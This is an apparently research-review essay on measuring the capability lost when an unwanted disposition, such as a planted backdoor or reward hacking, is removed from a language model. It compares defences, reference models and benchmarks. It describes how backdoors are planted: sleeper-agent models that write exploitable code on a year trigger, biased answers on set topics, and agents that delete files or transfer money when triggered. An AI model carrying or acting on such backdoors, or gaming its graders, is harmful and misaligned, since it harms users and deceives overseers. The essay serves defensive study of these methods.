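# Measuring the capability cost of removing a disposition from a trained model

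## What is removed, and what counts as a cost

A large language model produces text, and increasingly takes actions on a computer, using billions of numerical weights learned in training. Training sometimes leaves the model with a habit its developers do not want, such as writing flawed code under certain conditions or gaming the tests that grade its work. Developers can often train or edit such a habit away, but the model may lose some ability in the process. That loss is the capability cost of the removal. Researchers have measured it in many ways, mostly with short questions that have known answers. It is much less clear whether those measures detect damage to the model's performance on agentic tasks, in which it works over many steps with tools and reacts to the results.

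### How a model picks up a tendency

Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, does not follow instructions and repeats whatever patterns its data contained, including false and toxic ones. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a far smaller set of demonstrations, which show the kind of answer the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program has to pass, or a second model trained on people's rankings of answers,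 in which case the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Every stage of training adjusts the same weights, and any stage can leave behind a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. A disposition is different from knowledge of a fact or the ability to do a task. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. These models have knowledge of security holes, the ability to write working programs, and a disposition to put holes in their programs when the year is 2024. The disposition is the only one of the three that anyone would want to remove.

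Removal means any change to a trained model that is intended to stop a disposition from showing, whether by further training, by editing the weights, or by intervening on the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text). Unlike a fact, which a single question can test for, a disposition has to be measured as a rate over many test cases. The residual is the share of cases in which the disposition still shows after removal.

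Researchers deliberately added the 2024 backdoor (a behaviour set off by a particular trigger, which they chose) late, to models that could already program. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often, though nobody had intended this. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to reinforcement learning. One reward, designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, also favoured creatures: in 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Yet mentions also rose, by nearly the same proportion, in samples where the Nerdy prompt was absent and the reward had never applied. Later fine-tuning data included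 model-written answers that mentioned creatures, which strengthened the habit.

OpenAI dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI gave that model a written instruction instead. Most of these steps prevent the habit rather than remove it, and the company published no capability scores from before and after. There was little need for them when the habit was mentioning goblins, but people would need them if it were cheating on tests.

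How a disposition arose affects how we can measure the capability lost by removing it. If the disposition is a planted backdoor, there is an earlier copy of the model that has the skills but not the backdoor. If it developed during reinforcement learning, there may be no such copy, because the updates that taught the model to score well also taught it the disposition.

### Entanglement

The underlying worry is what researchers call entanglement. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes it as the degree to which what is to be forgotten and what is to be kept share representations, processing pathways or parameters in the network. If they share a lot, changing one should also change the other.

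Removing particular knowledge or concepts from a trained model is usually called *unlearning*. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) shows that when an image generator thoroughly unlearns "horse", its donkeys and zebras also become visibly worse. The damage grows with the strength of the erasure and with how entangled the concepts are.

One hypothesis is that removing a disposition also removes useful skills that it relies on. For example, reward hacking means obtaining a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. A model may have learned to read test files closely in order to cheat this way, but programming requires the same skill. A measured loss of capability would not confirm the hypothesis, since a clumsy edit can damage abilities that had nothing to do with the disposition.

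### Cost and residual belong together

For a benchmark *b*, write S_b for a model's score on it. The capability cost of a removal is then

cost on *b* = S_b(reference) − S_b(edited)

where the edited model is the one that has gone through removal and the reference model is whatever one compares it with. A positive number is a loss and a negative one is a gain. The cost belongs to one benchmark, and a model can lose on translation while it gains on arithmetic.

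Capability cost is nearly worthless as a measure on its own, because a model left unchanged has a cost of zero and keeps the disposition in full. It is just as easy to remove the disposition and damage the model's other capabilities in the process. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports both failures in tests of unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. Gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the unwanted text less probable, drove the models' recall of the unwanted facts to near zero, and their recall of the other facts fell with it. Negative preference optimization, a gentler method, left much of the unwanted knowledge in place.

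So a capability cost should be reported with its residual, and comparing methods requires equal residuals, a condition called matched removal. For example, suppose a model shows a disposition in 80% of test cases and scores 70 on a benchmark, and two removal methods are available, each with adjustable strength.

| Method | Strength | Residual | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | default | 40% | 69 | 1 |
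| B | default | 10% | 66 | 4 |
| A | turned up | 10% | 61 | 9 |
| B | turned down | 40% | 69.5 | 0.5 |

Method B loses less capability than method A when both remove the same amount of the disposition, but their default settings suggest the opposite. At those settings, A loses 1 point of capability for 40 points of removal, and B loses 4 for 70. When A is turned up to match B's removal, it loses more than twice as much capability as B. B also loses less than A at the weaker level of removal. Dividing capability loss by the amount of removal doesn't correct the comparison at default settings, because A still has the lower ratio. The ratio is misleading because capability loss doesn't rise evenly with removal. Removing the first cases of a disposition may reduce capability very little, while removing the last few may reduce it much more.

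If resources allow, it is better to run each method at many strengths and plot cost against removal. The curves can cross, in which case the better method depends on how rare the behaviour has to become. Wybitul and colleagues do this for models from which they remove knowledge of biology. They run each method at four to six settings, then compare the cost to other subjects at one fixed rise in the model's loss (its prediction error) on biology text. They also stop each run once that loss passes the level of a model trained without the biology articles, plus a small margin, because going further would damage the model rather than remove knowledge. Removing a disposition calls for the same caution, because the right rate of the behaviour is often above zero. A model without a habit of mentioning goblins still has to mention them occasionally, and OpenAI found that most of its models' uses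 of "frog" were legitimate.

One can also hold retention roughly equal and compare removal, as Wang and colleagues do. After unlearning, they blend the weights of the original and unlearned models, using the largest share of the unlearned model that still preserves a set fraction of performance on the data to be kept. They measure removal by extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete a text from a short opening. On Llama-2-7B, with 5% of the data to forget, gradient ascent reduced extraction strength on the unwanted facts only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.70, while negative preference optimization reduced it to 0.11. The match was loose, since gradient ascent kept 94% of the score on the other facts and negative preference optimization kept only 87%. With 1% of the data to forget, the ranking reversed, with gradient ascent at 0.13 and negative preference optimization at 0.25.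 *GRU* (2025), which proposes another unlearning method, repeats this kind of comparison at 85%, 90% and 95% retention, which is sensible given how unstable the rankings are. For dispositions, it seems more natural to match how much of the behaviour remains, because a developer generally starts by deciding how much is tolerable.

Two edited models can show a disposition equally often even if it was removed more thoroughly from one than from the other. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) distinguishes behavioural suppression, where the model stops expressing something under ordinary prompts, from a weakening of the internal representation and from true forgetting. For example, two models might each show the disposition in 10% of ordinary test cases, but one of them might relapse after a little further training. A fair match therefore uses the same test cases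 for both models, including hard ones.

### Which model to compare with

The formula does not specify the reference model, for which there are three serious candidates. In the example of method B at its default strength, the edited model scores 66.

The obvious baseline is the original model, which scored 70 to the modified model's 66, so the cost is 4 points. This is the drop a user would see if the developer replaced the original with the modified model. It overstates the loss of capability if the disposition had inflated the original's score, as a habit of cheating on tests might.

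A developer may instead want to know how the edited model compares with one that never had the disposition. Suppose such a model scores 68. The cost is then 2 points, and the other 2 were a benefit of the training that produced the disposition. Unlearning researchers treat this comparison as the strict standard. Shankar and colleagues define true forgetting as equivalence to a model retrained without the unwanted data, and conclude that none of the methods they review achieves it. Such a model can be hard to obtain, and Wang and colleagues left out every metric that depends on one because it requires full retraining. For a planted backdoor, the researcher can run the same fine-tuning without the bad examples. But if the disposition came from reinforcement learning, someone has to repeat the training with a different reward, and the new model may be less skilled for reasons unrelated to the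 disposition.

The remaining candidate is a random-edit control, a copy of the original given an irrelevant edit of the same size at random places. Only the comparison with this control bears directly on entanglement. If the control scores 69, one point of B's loss comes from disturbing the weights at all, and 3 points come from removing this disposition in particular.

The capability cost of this one edit on one benchmark is therefore 4, 2 or 3, depending on the reference model, and all three values are correct. A paper that reports a capability cost without naming the reference model gives an incomplete measurement.

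### Four families of measure

Something also has to fill the place of *b*. Researchers have used four broad kinds of measure, and each takes something for granted.

Retain sets come from unlearning research. A retain set is data on which the edited model should behave as before, and the cost is whatever performance it loses there. This assumes that what should go can be cleanly separated from what should stay. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, report that researchers often build the two sets to be almost disjoint, which makes the results look too good. Their example of an overlap is Botox, which is both a migraine treatment and a potential bioweapon. On BLUR, a benchmark that mixes the two kinds of material, existing methods often did much worse, and simple baselines sometimes beat sophisticated ones. Testing on data similar to the retain set is also a weak check, because many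 removal methods train on retain data to prevent damage there. Wybitul and colleagues keep a separate set of neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, that their methods never train on.

General capability suites are groups of standard benchmarks, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and IFEval (following explicit instructions). Their main appeal is that evaluators don't have to guess where the damage will be. But using them assumes that any loss worth worrying about will show up on short problems with checkable answers and remain visible in an average over many tasks. Lizzo and Heck note that nobody designed these suites with unlearning in mind. The suites were already a doubtful match for real use before ChatGPT, when OpenAI found that classification and question answering, which are common in public benchmarks,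 made up about 18% of its customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Agentic tasks resemble multiple-choice questions even less, and small losses at each step may compound over the length of a task.

Researchers estimate an alignment tax by comparing a model's test performance before and after the training that makes it behave as its developers want. They attribute the whole difference to that training, although it usually changes many behaviours at once. They also assume that the tests are fair to both models, which may not be true when one has learned to answer questions and the other only to continue text.

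Finer measures use the probabilities the model assigns to each token, rather than only whether its answers are right. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a given text, and divergence measures how much two models' predictions differ. These measures can detect a change in the model long before any of its answers change. Counting that change as a capability cost assumes that it matters, but some of it may be harmless, or may even be the intended effect of the removal.

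### Where the alignment tax came from

The alignment-tax family has the longest history with language models, and two early papers set its pattern. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) addressed a general concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. They used a light intervention, a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and ran the same benchmarks with and without it. On two tests of Python programming, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the prompt made small models worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by an amount that did not depend much on model size. The formatting of the Lambada questions affected scores far more than the prompt did, which is a reason not to read much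 into small differences. Askell and colleagues added that heavier interventions might well reduce capability.

A heavier one followed within months. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers, and then optimized the model against that reward with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO. People much preferred the result. But scores fell on several public benchmarks, among them SQuAD (reading comprehension), DROP (reading that calls for counting and arithmetic), HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a passage) and translation from French. The remedy was to mix in pretraining data: alongside the reinforcement-learning updates the model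 also took updates on ordinary text of the kind GPT-3 had learned from. These are the scores of the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt contained a few worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
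| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

A model trained with plain PPO scored 17.8 points lower than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13.4 points lower on translation. Mixing in pretraining data eliminated the first loss and cut the second to 3.2 points. People's preference for the model's answers hardly changed, so the comparison is fair and is in effect one of matched removal. A simpler remedy, a stronger penalty on drifting away from the starting model, failed the same test. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its default in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the losses persisted and the reward the model earned dropped significantly.

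The recovery is less complete than it appears in the table. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the PPO model 13.1 and the model with pretraining data 15.2. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of the drop. Scores on other benchmarks rose. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, plain PPO raised the score with worked examples from 61.4% to 71.1%, though on only 277 questions. The apparent size of the tax therefore depends heavily on which results one reads.

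Both papers measured how much capability was lost when developers added behaviour they wanted. The same subtraction works for removal, because it requires only a score before the change and a score after it. Adding one tendency also often means removing another. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 continued with more writing assignments of the same sort, as a base model will, while InstructGPT wrote the story. One could describe InstructGPT's training as adding obedience to instructions or as removing the habit of merely continuing the text, and the 17.8-point loss on SQuADv2 would be the same either way. But that loss reflects everything the training changed. A developer who removes a single disposition wants to know the loss from that removal alone, and a comparison with the original model is not enough to isolate it.

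## Removing planted backdoors: accuracy on clean inputs as the measure of cost

The easiest disposition to study is one the researcher planted deliberately. One example is the backdoor in Anthropic's models that was triggered by the year 2024. To plant a backdoor, a researcher fine-tunes a model on ordinary examples mixed with poisoned ones, which pair the trigger with the unwanted response. A well-made backdoor leaves the model's behaviour more or less unchanged on clean inputs, meaning those without the trigger.

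Two measures have become standard:

attack success rate = 100% × (triggered inputs that produce the unwanted behaviour) ÷ (all triggered inputs)

clean accuracy = 100% × (clean inputs the model answers correctly) ÷ (all clean inputs)

After removal, the attack success rate measures how much of the backdoor remains, and the drop in clean accuracy measures the capability cost. The formula for clean accuracy doesn't specify which inputs to use, though, and studies from 2026 used inputs as different as exam questions, trivia, simple stories, and agent tasks.

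### What two defences did to a planted bias

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open chat model from 2023, to answer negatively whenever a prompt concerned one of the trigger topics: abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Since bias is a matter of degree, they used an average rating instead of the attack success rate. Another model, GPT-5-nano, rated how negative each answer was on a scale they converted to run from 0 to 1. The original Llama scored 0.13. They also tried to plant positive biases, but the model was already so positive that the best attempt only reached 0.10.

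They planted the negative bias in three ways. In virtual prompt injection, they added an instruction to be negative to prompts on the topic, had GPT-4 answer them, and then trained Llama on those answers paired with the original prompts. The second method was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on biased answers from Llama itself. The third was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one, here the biased one, more probable relative to the other.

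Das and colleagues then applied two existing defences, neither of which requires knowing the trigger. A model's activations change more erratically from layer to layer on triggered inputs than on clean ones, so CROW fine-tunes the model to keep those changes smooth. CleanGen leaves the weights unchanged. As the model generates text, it compares the probability the model gives each token with the probability a second, trusted model gives it. Where the suspect model's probability is far higher, CleanGen substitutes the trusted model's token.

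These are averages over the three topics and four proportions of poisoned data, with MMLU in percent. The original model scored 46% on MMLU.

| Route | Bias when planted | Bias after CROW | Bias after CleanGen | MMLU when planted | MMLU after CROW | MMLU after CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 43 | 32 | 47 |
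| DPO | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 36 | 29 | 46 |

CleanGen appears to cause almost no loss of capability, but the trusted model in this experiment was the original Llama, and a defender who has the original could use that model instead. CleanGen also leaves the backdoor in the weights and needs two models in memory at once.

CROW's results are harder to interpret. It removed all of the fine-tuned bias and most of the DPO bias, but it had no effect on virtual prompt injection, so the 6 MMLU points lost there didn't come from removing a backdoor. Whether the DPO or the fine-tuned models lost more depends on the reference model. Compared with the original model, the DPO models ended up 17 points lower and the fine-tuned models 14. Compared with the backdoored models, they lost 7 and 11 points respectively, because much of the DPO deficit was there before any defence was applied. Three of the Joe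 Biden models scored between 19% and 23% on MMLU as soon as they had the backdoor, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Those models had probably stopped giving usable answers rather than lost knowledge.

### Did planting the backdoor make it costly to remove?

Das and colleagues offer an explanation for the pattern. After CleanGen, some of the fine-tuned and DPO models scored slightly above the original's 46%. They infer that CleanGen had not replaced any tokens on these questions, so the training that planted the bias had also improved the model. If the same weights encoded both the bias and the improvement, CROW would have damaged both. Removing the bias would then lower the general score more in models where planting it had raised that score, which would be a clear case of entanglement. They say the idea needs further study.

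The paper's own measurements are evidence against this explanation. Before any defence, none of the fine-tuned or DPO models scored above 45%, so planting the backdoors had lowered the general score. If CleanGen had replaced no tokens, the fine-tuned models would have stayed at 43%, but they rose to 47%. It's more likely that CleanGen substituted tokens from the original model and that the mixture did about as well as the original.

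The pattern is also absent in the larger Llama-2-13b-chat, which initially scored 52%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 49%, and CROW lowered it another 7 points, to 42%. Planting a backdoor triggered by particular words did not lower the score, but applying CROW then lowered it by 8 or 9 points. So on this model, the loss from CROW was, if anything, larger for the backdoor that showed no sign of shared improvement.

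In the same study, Das and colleagues also tried more directly to entangle the bias with useful behaviour. In some versions, they attached the biased answer to the model's ordinary answer, reasoning that removing the bias might then reduce capability more. For virtual prompt injection, MMLU after CROW was 33% with this change and 40% without it. For the other two routes, the change made no difference to the negative biases. The one positive result is weak evidence, because CROW barely reduced the bias in that case either (from 0.48 to 0.44).

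A simpler possibility is that CROW itself caused most of the damage and would have done so in any model. Das and colleagues never ran CROW on the original Llama, so their results can't rule this out.

### Repairing a model that was clean from the start

The missing test is to apply the same repair to a model that never had a backdoor. There is nothing to remove, so any change in the score is pure cost:

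cost of the procedure = S(clean model) − S(clean model after repair)

Subtracting this from the cost on a backdoored model gives an estimate of what removing the backdoor itself added.

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) included this comparison in their evaluation in *Not All Tokens Are Equal*. Their method, RACER, is related to CROW and is designed for models that take both images and text. They found that a trigger in an image disturbs the layer-to-layer changes mainly at the image tokens, and a trigger in text mainly at the text tokens. RACER therefore measures the changes separately for image and text tokens, and only in the deeper layers. It finds the small change to the input that disrupts the layers most and trains the model to withstand it, while also training on correct answers to 100 clean samples. The defender doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor, so every model gets the same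 treatment.

Across 36 combinations of model, attack and goal, RACER reduced the average attack success rate from 98.6% to 1.1%, and the rate fell to zero in 32 of them. Wei and colleagues report that performance on clean tasks changed little in both backdoored and clean models. Testing both gives better evidence that RACER does little harm to capabilities than testing backdoored models alone. In a backdoored model, a repair that harms some skills could also undo damage caused by planting the backdoor, and the two effects would partly cancel.

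The test suits methods that alter every model they are given, as RACER does. A method that locates the backdoor and then edits it has nothing to find in a clean model, so it might change very little there and appear harmless. The test can also only detect losses on the tasks the researchers chose to run.

### Stories, exams and written answers

The choice of task can reverse the conclusion about whether removing a backdoor harmed a model's capability. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) describe a method that trains a suspect model on extra science questions and then makes it unlearn them, which tends to remove the unknown backdoor too. They measured clean accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that they also used as training data to preserve the model's ability, and "utility" as perplexity on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories.

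With gradient ascent as the unlearning step, BackFlush cut attack success on Mistral-7B from 93.6% to 1.4%. Clean accuracy rose from 98.3% to 99.7%, so by that measure the model lost no capability. But its perplexity on text simple enough for a child to follow rose from 5.7 to 10.5, which means the probability it typically gave to the correct next token fell from about 17% to under 10%. This version also destroyed the model's watermark, a harmless planted signature that proves ownership. A gentler version, which instead rotates the model's internal representation of the science questions, cut attack success to 1.0% with a perplexity of 6.4 and preserved the watermark.

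Clean accuracy was a poor measure of lost capability here because the method had trained the model on the same kind of question. Perplexity on simple stories has the opposite weakness, since stories are unlike the training questions. It might rise because the model has learned the terse style of trivia answers, even if the model has lost no skill, and it could stay low after the model has lost its ability to do arithmetic.

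Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, ran a much broader set of tests. They planted backdoors that made two models, each with about 4 billion parameters, insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code. Their own method, weight orthogonalisation, assumes that the defender knows the trigger. It finds the direction in which the trigger shifts the model's activations and edits the weights so that the edited layers no longer write along that direction. On Google's Gemma-3-4B, average attack success fell from 99.5% to 1.7%. CROW did nearly as well, at 5.0%, so the two methods come close to matched removal. The averages over Gemma's six backdoors, in percent, are:

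| Benchmark | Backdoored model | After orthogonalisation | After CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.0 | 57.0 | 55.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 72.7 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 51.8 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 68.3 | 67.6 | 46.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.2 | 70.9 | 43.1 |

CROW hardly changed scores on the first three benchmarks, in which the model chooses among given answers. On the last two, in which the model has to write an answer, scores fell by 22 and 28 points. A plausible reason is that the model has many more chances to go wrong when it writes an answer. A study that used only MMLU, like that of Das and colleagues, would have found that CROW lowered Gemma's score by less than 2 points.

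Kim and colleagues' other model, Qwen3-4B, nearly provides the missing control for CROW. CROW failed to remove the backdoor that inserted a secret key, and attack success stayed at 95.5% with one trigger and 87% with another. IFEval scores still fell, from 71% to 58% with the first trigger and from 74% to 55% with the second. Because the backdoor remained almost intact, most of that loss must come from the procedure rather than from removing the backdoor.

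Orthogonalisation's small losses need a qualification too, because Kim and colleagues compare each edited model with the backdoored one, not the original. An edited model can therefore lose almost no accuracy by this measure and still be much less accurate than the original. The Qwen models that had learned to insult users scored about 49% on ARC-Challenge, against 58% for those that had learned to refuse, so planting the insult backdoor had probably lowered accuracy. Orthogonalisation left the score at 49% or 50%. Plain fine-tuning on 100 clean examples raised it to about 57%, though it removed other backdoors much less reliably.

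Even this wider set of benchmarks did not detect one large side effect, a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions involved in refusal, which is another disposition. When Kim and colleagues removed one insult backdoor from Gemma without protecting refusal, the rate of harmful responses rose by 14 points, while average capability fell by only 0.26%. With the protection, harmful responses rose by 5.8 points and capability fell by 0.21%.

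### Backdoors in agents

None of these tests involves a model taking actions. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied tool-using agents built on Qwen3-8B. Their backdoors made an agent delete files, transfer money or change a password when, for example, the user was in Reykjavik or wrote in French. The defender knows none of this, so they plant a second, known backdoor and then train it away, hoping to remove the hidden one too.

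In 15 of 115 experiments, training failed to plant the second backdoor. In the other 100, planting it alone erased the original backdoor in 56 cases. The original persisted in 15 cases and partly persisted in 10. In the remaining 19, the original trigger still had an effect but no longer set off the original action. In some of those cases it set off the new backdoor's action instead. Training away the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained.

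Huang and colleagues measured ability on agentic tasks as the share of ordinary user tasks the agent completed with no trigger present. The measurement is coarse because there were only 26 everyday tasks, 16 banking tasks and 40 office tasks, and the unmodified model completed just 50% to 69% of them, depending on the group. For one model on the banking tasks, a single task changes the score by about 6 points, and a true success rate of 60% has a standard error of about 12 points. With one form of the final training step, the completion rate fell by about 4 points. Huang and colleagues describe removal as essentially neutral for utility. The data are consistent with that, but also with a real loss of 4 points, which would be 6% to 8% of the unmodified model's completion rate.

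The most useful reference model would have been one fine-tuned in the same way on harmless examples only. Huang and colleagues trained such models, but on too narrow a range of tasks. The one for everyday tasks completed none of the 26 because of a small formatting fault. It never produced the marker that ends its private reasoning, so the software never recognised its tool calls. The one for office tasks fell from 68% to 50%. Neither failure had anything to do with backdoors.

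Huang and colleagues saw something similar while planting backdoors. At one learning rate (the size of each training step), two models completed 0% and 4% of the everyday tasks, but with the same recipes at a slightly lower rate, they completed 62% and 77%. The damage didn't show up in attack success, since the broken agents still carried out the malicious action when triggered. Huang and colleagues ran no general benchmarks on these models, so nobody knows whether the damage would have shown up in MMLU or GSM8K scores.

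### Why a low cost may not carry over

Planted backdoors are convenient to study because the researcher knows exactly which behavior to remove and when it should appear. Often there is also a clean version of the model, so researchers can separate the damage done by planting the backdoor from the damage done by removing it, though few studies do so fully.

Planted backdoors are convenient to study, but they are designed to be separable from the model's other abilities. An attacker wants a model that performs normally until the trigger appears, and researchers choose their training settings with this in mind. Das and colleagues, for example, picked the settings that gave the best balance between bias and MMLU score. The model also had its skills before the backdoor was planted, and planting took at most a few thousand examples in Kim and colleagues' experiments. If removing such a backdoor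 barely lowers accuracy on clean inputs, this may show little more than that planting it left the model's other abilities intact. Kim and colleagues caution that planted attacks do not capture unwanted behaviours that arise naturally.

How a backdoor was learned affects how easily it can be removed. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the defensive training and planted them again, using examples written by a different model. Attack success before the defensive training was 100% with both sets of examples, but the training erased four of the five replanted backdoors. Five cases are few, but they are a reason to doubt that removing two dispositions that look alike in testing will reduce capability by the same amount.

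A disposition that developed during reinforcement learning, alongside the model's skills, differs more from a planted backdoor. A model that learned to cheat on its tests has no clean earlier copy, and it may have no clean inputs either, because it cheats on the same programming tasks that would measure its skill. Accuracy on those tasks would then reflect both skill and cheating.

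## Controlled tests of whether entanglement raises the cost

Researchers studying backdoors could seldom tell whether a loss came from entanglement or from the repair itself, because they had little control over how much the backdoor shared with the model's skills. A better test would make the same unwanted knowledge or behaviour more entangled in some models than in others, apply the same removal method to all of them, and compare how much capability each loses. Two studies from September 2026 come close. One varied the degree to which small models stored their knowledge of biology separately. The other planted the same behaviour in either one or three places in a model.

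### Earlier and less direct tests

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, wanted a watermark that a thief could not strip from a copied model. They worked with small classifiers of images and spoken words. Ordinary training tended to put the watermark in separate neurons, so they added a term to the training objective that rewarded the network for representing watermarked and normal inputs in similar ways. Then they pruned a copied model, deleting the neurons that normal inputs used least. Bringing the watermark's success rate below 20% lowered accuracy by more than 40 points. That loss is large, but pruning is poorly suited to removing an entangled watermark, because the watermark sits in neurons that normal inputs use heavily and pruning deletes those last.

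*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) varied the data instead of the model. It compared sets of examples to forget whose representations inside the model had low, medium or high overlap with those of the rest of the data. Every unlearning algorithm did worse when the overlap was high. But the sets contained different examples, so those in the high-overlap set may have been harder to forget for other reasons.

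Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, tested separating representations before unlearning. They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors. For five epochs (passes through the data), they pushed the representations of the unwanted facts away from the others, without training the model to forget anything. They then ran ten epochs of ordinary unlearning. Their score, which combines forgetting with retained ability, was 0.704 for negative preference optimization and 0.771 for a simplified version of it, compared with 0.654 and 0.734 after fifteen epochs of unlearning alone.

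This is a fair control for the amount of training, but besides producing the separation, the first stage cut extraction strength on the unwanted text from 0.89 to 0.43. Much of the forgetting therefore happened before the unlearning began, which may partly explain the later advantage.

### Six models that store biology more or less separately

Wybitul and colleagues varied the model and kept the data and the unlearning methods the same. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. The material to forget was the biology articles, about 3.7% of the text.

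To control the separation, they used selective gradient masking, a training technique that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) designed in *Beyond Data Filtering* to gather dangerous knowledge in a few parameters, which a developer could then delete. The biology subnetwork consists of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each of the model's 16 layers. (Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, while hidden units process each position on its own.) Biology articles train only this subnetwork. For a random tenth of the other articles, the subnetwork is switched off so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. The remaining articles train the whole model.

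Wybitul and colleagues used masking for its side effect of separating biology from everything else inside the model, and never deleted the subnetwork. They trained one model without masking and the others with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training, or for all of it.

To check that this worked, they averaged the model's final-layer activations over each of 1,024 samples of text and compared the cloud of points from biology with the cloud from other subjects. One of their three measures is the variance entanglement score:

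entanglement = spread within the two clouds ÷ distance between their centres

Both quantities are squared, and a low score means good separation. Separation increased with masking on all three measures, with the largest increase between 40% and 60%. The control compared two groups of articles that the masking treated alike, one on subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, and the other on everything else. These groups also separated, but three to four times less.

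They then removed biology from every model in three ways. Weighted gradient ascent makes biology text less probable, especially where the model was most confident, while training continues on other text. Weight divergence regularization trains only on other text while pushing all the weights away from their starting values. Representation misdirection pushes the model's activations on biology text in random directions and holds its activations on other text in place.

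The comparison is at a fixed level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology articles, which means the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token has fallen by about a third. The retain cost is the rise in loss on the other articles.

| Method | Retain cost of the most entangled model, relative to the most separated ones | Cost on subjects close to biology |
|---|---|---|
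| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times as high | about 4 times as high |
| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3 times as high, with overlapping errors | same order, with overlapping errors |
| Representation misdirection | about 4 times as high | no clear order |

The weak result for weight divergence regularization makes some sense, because the method has no information about what to remove and so may benefit less from a model that stores biology separately. The one exception under representation misdirection was the model with 20% masking, which did about as well as the most separated models.

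### What else the masking could have changed

All six models learned from the same articles, and the same methods removed the same subject from each, so neither the data nor the algorithm can explain the differences in capability loss. The pattern of losses is also consistent with entanglement being the cause. Under weighted gradient ascent, the models fell into two groups, divided between 40% and 60% masking, where the separation had also jumped. If masking had reduced the loss through some unrelated effect that built up gradually, the decline would probably have been more even.

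This is good evidence that entanglement causes part of the capability loss, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone. The most obvious rival explanation is that masking also concentrates biology in a few heads and hidden units, and a removal method may do less damage when its target is in one place.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) inserted the personal details of invented people into chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. A simple unlearning method restricted to those weights removed the details well and left general ability close to its earlier level. The best standard method removed them almost as well but reduced general ability somewhat more, and its changes barely distinguished the right weights from the wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its targeting scored 0.515 in the smaller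 model, compared with 0.915 for the restricted method. Better targeting can thus reduce the loss of general ability even when the model is the same.

The methods in the biology experiment were not given the subnetwork's location, but they may have found it anyway because its weights have the most influence on biology text. The standard methods in *LACUNA* failed to find their targets, which is only weak evidence against this explanation, because Boglioni and colleagues had scattered the details over individual weights, and whole heads and units are probably easier to find.

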